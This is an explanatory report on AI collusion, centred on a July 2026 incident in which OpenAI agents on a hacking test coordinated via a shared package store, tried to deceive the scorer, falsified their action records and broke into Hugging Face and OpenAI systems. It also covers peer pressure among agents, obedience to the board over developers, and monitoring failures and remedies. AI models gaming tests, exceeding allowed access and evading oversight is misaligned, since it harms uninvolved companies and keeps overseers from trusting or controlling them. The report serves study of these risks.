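Changing the market had a larger effect in the Q-learning simulations. When an additional seller entered and left at random, the programs' profits fell from 85% to less than 60% of the way from competitive profits to a monopolist's, and undercutting was often profitable. Removing the programs' memory of past prices reduced collusion even more. But Calvano and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation in which sellers chose quantities instead of prices, and programs without a memory restricted supply even more than programs with one.

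Shopping agents could in principle put pressure on sellers by comparing every offer. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learn to exploit the biases of such agents, without any agreement. Bansal and colleagues found one such bias in Magentic Marketplace, where agents tended to prefer the first offer.

Authorities could also make companies responsible for what their software does. Clark and Ershov describe two proposals by Germany's Monopolies Commission for use if the evidence of collusion grows. Companies under investigation would have to prove that their software did not contribute to the offence, which would require records of their agents' instructions, notes and prices. Regulators currently lack these records. Outside developers could also become liable.

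## Unsanctioned cooperation: the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They did this mainly to learn how to cheat on the test, and they harmed a company that had no part in it. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), appeared on the same day with a technical report.

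### How the agents found one another

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a program and a description of one flaw in it, and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough computation to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

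Many of the tasks were impossible because the assigned flaw gave no access to the flag. Agents that got stuck searched their surroundings for another way to pass. They had no permitted internet access, but they could download software packages from a shared store. One agent noticed that others were using the store and that it could leave text there for them to read. Late on 8 July it left a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

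Agents had used the store in this way before. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training left a note there on 12 May asking others for a missing file, and more notes followed. Heavy use by agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI then rebuilt the store, unknowingly erasing the old message board, and the new one appeared within days.

### From cheating to an attack

Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the correct flag for any task, but they didn't think this was enough. Some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained without using the assigned flaw. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, such as swapping the program under test for an easier one, falsifying the record of their own actions or interfering with the scoring. Agents falsified actions in about 7%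 of the transcripts, but only in small tests as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell.

Agents were looking for records of earlier ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face that might contain clues about the scorer. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials that users had exposed online. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data, and in the afternoon another agent ran commands on the company's servers. OpenAI found that the agents also downloaded four private code repositories.

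At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Over the following week, agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's security staff noticed on 19 July.

### A mistaken belief that the agents could not test

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the one they had. An agent could have tested the belief by submitting that flag, but this would have ended its run, and it could not have told the others the result. Unlike a group with a hidden profile, these agents shared a great deal of information, but none had the decisive fact.

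Agents spread the mistake through the message board along with the correct flags. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with a large compute budget asked the board's founder for notes. The notes included the method for finding flags and a warning that the scorer was strict. The new agent later coordinated hundreds of others in projects to deceive the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues used a language model to look for the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

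| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Credentials or computers that agents could share | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. The two motives also overlap, since the records might have contained clues about the scorer.

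Telling the agents how OpenAI scored the test could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because many of them would have lost their main reason for it. But they would probably still have cheated by submitting the flags they had worked out, and OpenAI might have mistaken their results for hacking skill.

People at OpenAI also lacked information that their colleagues had. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the store to communicate, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the board or understand the importance of the messages.

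### One coordinator among many

The agent that received the founder's notes sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from roughly 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July, when other agents were directing the attack. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about a sixth to a half.

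A coordinator can reach this many agents without controlling most of what they do. If an agent takes on three assignments, each with a 10% chance of coming from the coordinator, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

The coordinator also lost interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection between the site and the programs under test. Removing the coordinator might have slowed the projects to deceive the scorer, but other agents were leading the attack by then. Every agent on the board could read every message, so the group was closer to a mesh than to a star, which depends on its centre.

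The agents invented rules for working together, which let them ask others to wait, claim ownership of a shared tool or veto a plan. These rules worked only some of the time. One agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, received no reply and went ahead. After another agent accidentally posted under a peer's name, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

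The agents' similarity probably made cooperation easier. They often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. Two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Without the board, the agents might still have had the same ideas, but they could not have used one another's discoveries.

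### A success that drew in hundreds

Until the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. The share rose above 90% that day, after the first agent obtained private data from Hugging Face and another repeated the method and posted it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

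This was a feedback loop in which each success attracted more agents, who found further ways into Hugging Face's systems. Hundreds of agents could read the same announcement, so the process differed from an error spreading from neighbour to neighbour. Most of them wanted information about the scorer, so they had a reason to join even if nobody else did.

Some agents did rely on their peers' judgement. OpenAI describes one that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it recognised that this would be unauthorised. Another agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

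The attack slowed after the mass shutdown on 12 July, which ended the runs of all eleven agents that the investigators had ranked as its main coordinators. The attack may have depended on those agents, but many ordinary participants stopped at the same time, and the search had found little about the scorer. The timing doesn't show which of these factors slowed the attack.

### Which agents went looking, and what training had taught them

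The agents on the board were not a random sample. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Compared with one of the other 700 tasks, an unsolved task was therefore

(93/198) / (7/700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up. Agents with more computation to spend were also more likely to take part. Being stuck for a long time acted as a filter, and it mostly let through agents that were already looking for a way around the test.

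This filter better explains which agents reached the board than why they cooperated there. Training, the level of selection that changes the model itself, may better explain their cooperation. In a review of millions of past runs, OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by exploiting the systems around them. This behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

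OpenAI trains its models to hand parts of a task to subagents and exchange messages with them. The company suspects that the research model generalised from this training to cooperation nobody had permitted. One of its researchers told the investigators that such training might also explain why agents obeyed requests from strangers on the board. Wijk and colleagues could not test this because their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. A direct test would compare two models that differed only in whether they had received this training.

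Agents from another company have behaved somewhat similarly. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. Anthropic probably trains subagents too, so this case doesn't show whether that training led to the coordination or the agents learned more generally that cooperation brings rewards. The foundation would find the second explanation more worrying.

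### Experiments that made sense only for a group

Some agents tried to learn about the scorer by arranging for a report to reach the board after they had submitted their answers. They would never see the report, and a fault in the arrangement could make them fail. Others tried to disable the program they were supposed to attack, hoping the system would load an easier version. If it didn't, they had almost no chance of passing.

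The coordinator assigned recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little computation left. Some recruiters applied pressure. One told a hesitant agent to honour its commitment, arguing that the agent's own score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds of others. In an early experiment, a volunteer tried to force its computer to restart and never posted again. Its peers warned everyone not to repeat the test.

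Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of passing its own task. An experiment would destroy that chance but raise the chance of each of *n* peers by *d*. An agent that values a peer's success as much as its own should volunteer if

*nd* > *p*

With *p* = 10% and *d* = 0.1 percentage points, this requires more than 100 peers. A lone agent has no peers to help, so it should never volunteer. Many volunteers also believed that the scorer would reject them for having seen the flag, so their *p* was close to zero and they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed reporting on the scorer thought it still had a good chance of passing, and it removed its own reporting device minutes before submitting.

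In these experiments, information asymmetry and network effects come close to compounding in the strict sense, because neither alone would have produced many of them. Uncertainty about the scorer gave agents something to find out, and the board let an agent that gave up its run report the result to others. The same can't be established for the attack as a whole, because nobody has tested agents that had the same mistaken belief but no way to communicate.

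Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that even a very long-running single agent could not have. They also note that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to deceive the scorer they imagined, and OpenAI says the effort did not improve their scores.

### How much a group adds to its members' abilities

Anthropic's search for security flaws allows a more controlled comparison, because some copies of Mythos Preview shared a forum while others worked independently.

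| | Coordinating group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |

The group seems three times as efficient as the independent agents, but Anthropic had told the independent agents to search the projects' core code, and roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic found the cost per flaw comparable. Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search easier places. Independent agents with the same freedom might have done as well, unless copies of one model all chose the same places.

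The two methods together found 275 flaws, with only 12 in common. A developer with a fixed budget might do better to split it between them than to choose one.

Cooperation probably adds more to an attack than to a search for flaws, where a flaw found in one project counts even if no one finds another. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents built on earlier steps, and one agent's discovery became the starting point for hundreds of others. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that a group can take more actions before defenders respond, and that one agent can prompt another to look for a weakness it would not have thought of on its own.

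### Whether groups behave worse than their members

William Anderson, research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued in August 2026 that safety often does not carry over from agents to groups. A group may lack a safety property that all its members have, or gain a dangerous ability that none of them has. In Anderson's clearest example, hackers divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. The agents' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring both failed because the harm was hard to see in any one task.

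Anderson also cites experimental and theoretical work. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behaved more unethically than the same model did alone. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showed that agents that each accept correction from people can form a group that does not.

The attack on Hugging Face supports the argument less directly. Many of the agents involved were visibly breaking the rules, and they often acknowledged this in their reasoning. A monitor that read each transcript on its own could have caught them, but OpenAI had not run its monitors on this test.

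The high rate of participation doesn't show that the group corrupted its members either. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 agents would attack Hugging Face without encouragement. If all 50 find the board and ten of the others do too, then 83% of the agents on the board will attack, compared with 5% of all agents, even if no agent influences another. Anderson acknowledges that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already trying to cheat, and that such agents may also have been more open to bad advice.

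The transcripts contain some direct evidence that peers both encouraged and restrained agents. The agent that had paused resumed after a peer told it to go. Another agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A peer vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the agent dropped the plan. Both continued to use computers that agents had broken into.

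A few agents declined to take part. One judged the attack malicious and avoided it, and another decided that the group was clearly hacking and that it should not join. According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But when the investigators searched all their transcripts, they found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some thought it was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. One agent that noticed an exposed private key called for urgent action on the message board instead. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) concludes that agents treated the board as an authority, apparently equal to a developer's instructions.

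### Whether persistent groups grow more ambitious

Anderson also expects unsanctioned groups to develop more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, for three reasons:

- Formation: an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help, so it is more likely to look for others.
- Drift: if members sometimes acquire new goals, the ambitious ones may spread furthest, because they give an agent more reason to influence its peers.
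- Selection: when developers shut groups down, the most persistent and best hidden ones survive.

Anderson calls the evidence from this incident mixed. The agents looked for one another mainly after getting stuck, which fits the argument about formation. However, they were stuck because their tasks were broken, and passing a test is a modest goal. Anderson expects the agents that still get stuck as models improve to be those with the most ambitious goals. This assumes that developers don't keep accidentally giving agents impossible tasks.

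The argument about drift has less support because the group stayed focused on the test. OpenAI reports that some agents shifted from seeking what would help with their own tasks to collecting access and credentials for the group. This aim was broader, but the access and credentials were still useful for cheating. The later break-in at OpenAI might show whether the agents' goals changed, but the outside investigators did not examine that period.

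On selection, Anderson points out that agents rebuilt the message board after OpenAI had erased it. That shows persistence, but selection requires several groups, of which only some survive. The agents that rebuilt the board were newly started, but they ran on a model that had trained while the earlier board existed, so the habit of building one could have survived in the model instead of in the group. Anderson doesn't expect this one incident to affect future models much. But if such incidents recur and enter training data, each generation of models might become more inclined to form groups.

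### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes criticism of this scope and of the six days the investigators had at OpenAI's offices. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computation, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They acknowledge considering whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but say they stand by their conclusions.

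The transcripts and messages cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July, so the counts of participants are probably close to the true numbers. Explanations of why the agents acted as they did are less certain. Many transcripts are millions of tokens long, and the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had given malicious code a misleading description.

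Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they could not rule it out. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, because copies may fail in the same way.

### Remedies

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company improved the system with hindsight, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of attack. OpenAI also found that agents on ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. How a company sets up its agents can evidently matter a great deal, even when the model stays the same.

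OpenAI is also isolating its agents' computers more strictly, which addresses the network. Rewarding agents for reporting a broken task and stopping would address the filter that brought them to the board. This could have kept most of them away, because nearly all the tasks they discussed were ones no model had solved.

A third change is to train agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. That might have stopped the agent that resumed its attack when a peer told it to. It probably would not have corrected the mistake about the scorer, because the agents received that as information from a helpful peer, not as an instruction.
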